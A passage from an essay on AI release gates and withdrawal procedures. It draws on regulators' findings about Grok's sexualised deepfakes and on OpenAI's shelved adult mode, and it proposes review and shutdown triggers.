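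The problem continued for months. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on xAI's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

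Canada's privacy regulator has reached the clearest verdict so far. It examined whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information for explicit deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would consider that use appropriate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) announced in June that both companies had broken federal privacy law, and that xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy. The commissioner recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted only some of his recommendations and that he found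 the violation was continuing.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January to examine X's duties under the Online Safety Act. It had made no finding by its October update. That month it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified users see pornography. Ofcom can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. But it can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland have opened their own inquiries.

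The case most directly about a release gate is the European Commission's investigation into whether X assessed Grok's functions before adding them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It was still open in early December. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X has produced under the Act and found that none assessed Grok. One report discussed CSAM and rated its spread on X as a low risk.

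This release does little to support the case for learning from real use. If the editor undressed people in even one of ten attempts, 30 attempts with volunteers' photographs before launch would have had a 96 percent chance of exposing the fault, which X instead learned about from several million public images.

### Changes that should reopen the gate

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, recommends a new review when an update greatly expands what a model can do, creates new risks or widens its harmful uses. One of its examples is adding video to a text model. Photo editing on X would clearly have qualified. The July update to Grok probably wouldn't have, because it added no ability and nobody expected it to create a risk. A developer therefore needs a list of changes that trigger a review, based on which parts of the system engineers modify as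 well as on the effects they expect.

| Change | Tests to repeat before users get it |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All of them |
| System prompt, or code that adds instructions | A short automated test for hate, exploitation and over-refusal |
| New function, such as photo editing | All exploitation tests, and any others the function affects |
| New setting, such as public replies on a social network | Hate and exploitation, with realistic threads and pictures |
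| New or adjusted filter | Recall for every group, and over-refusal |
| New language or younger audience | All content tests for those users |
| Return of a withheld function | The same tests as for a new function |

Engineers may change a prompt several times a day, so a full review each time would be impractical. Running a few hundred automated test prompts takes minutes and can catch gross faults like the one in July, though it can't replace the full gate.

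### OpenAI's adult mode

Some releases are acceptable only for certain users. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the plan more than once, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. In guidance published around June, OpenAI still ruled out erotica except in contexts such as art or science.

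The plan relied partly on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point this software misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. Each such error would give a minor access to adult mode. OpenAI could make the software stricter, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors. OpenAI would have to ask those adults for identification, which many people don't want to give to a chatbot company.

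For such a release, the share of minors who get past the age check should have its own absolute threshold. The developer should measure this share on users whose ages it knows, with separate results for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are the hardest to tell from adults. If the software can't meet the threshold, the developer can require proof of age from everyone who wants the function. A limited preview should require proof of age anyway, because using the preview to measure how many minors get past the software would mean showing them erotica.

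### A withdrawal procedure

Both Grok cases show why a company should decide in advance what will make it withdraw a product. One confirmed violation is a sensible reason to block a launch, but too strict a threshold for shutting down a product that makes billions of images. Staff should investigate each violation and withdraw the function if they can reproduce the failure. They can test for sexual images of adults using volunteers' photographs, and for sexual images of children with the generator disconnected.

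| Trigger | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| A plain request repeatedly gets past the safeguards against sexual images of children or real people | Switch off the function in every product |
| The chatbot dehumanises a group in reply to an ordinary request | Undo the latest change, and stop public replies if that doesn't help |
| Pictures repeatedly contradict history or the group the user named | Stop generating pictures of people until engineers fix the fault |
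| A safety filter stops working | Stop the function until the filter is back |
| Use of a function triples in a day without explanation | A person reviews a random sample within an hour |

The last trigger would have helped X, where the number of images rose about fourteenfold. By the Times's estimate, about eight images in a random sample of 20 would have been sexualised images of women.

The employee on duty should be able to switch off a function at any hour without asking a manager. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts service for a few hours, whereas a delay can harm thousands of people. Turning the function back on should require the same sign-off as a launch. The company should protect employees who stop a product in good faith but turn out to be mistaken, or they will hesitate next time.

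Microsoft recommends a written plan for returning to an earlier version, an estimate of how long it will take to respond to an incident, and the ability to block harmful answers and abusive users immediately. Engineers need to keep the last approved model, prompt and filters together, since an old model with a new prompt is an untested combination. They should practise switching back before launch. If the earlier version has the same fault, as it might with a newly discovered jailbreak, they have to turn the function off instead.

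Switching off the function doesn't remove the images it has already made. The company should delete them from its own services, stop its recommendation software from spreading them, and help victims find copies elsewhere. It should report CSAM to the authorities and preserve the evidence they need. A company that has published a model's weights can only take down its own copy, ask hosting sites to remove theirs, and warn developers who use the model.

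Outsiders need a way to report faults to a person. In May 2026 the security company Mindgard told OpenAI about a prompt that made ChatGPT produce gruesome and sometimes sexualised images. Mindgard received only an automated reply, and OpenAI took further action after the BBC asked about the problem. A reasonable rule would require a person to read every report of sexual exploitation within an hour. It would also require the company to publish a first account of any withdrawal within three days, including the number of people affected and what the company still doesn't know.

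The function should return only after engineers have found the cause, added the failure to the permanent tests, and passed the original gate with new prompts. The tests have to cover everywhere people can use the function, because a restriction on X did not apply to Grok's own app. The company should then publish the test results, including the failure rate and the number of attempts. After that, it should restart with a small group of users, as Google did when it restored Gemini's pictures of people.
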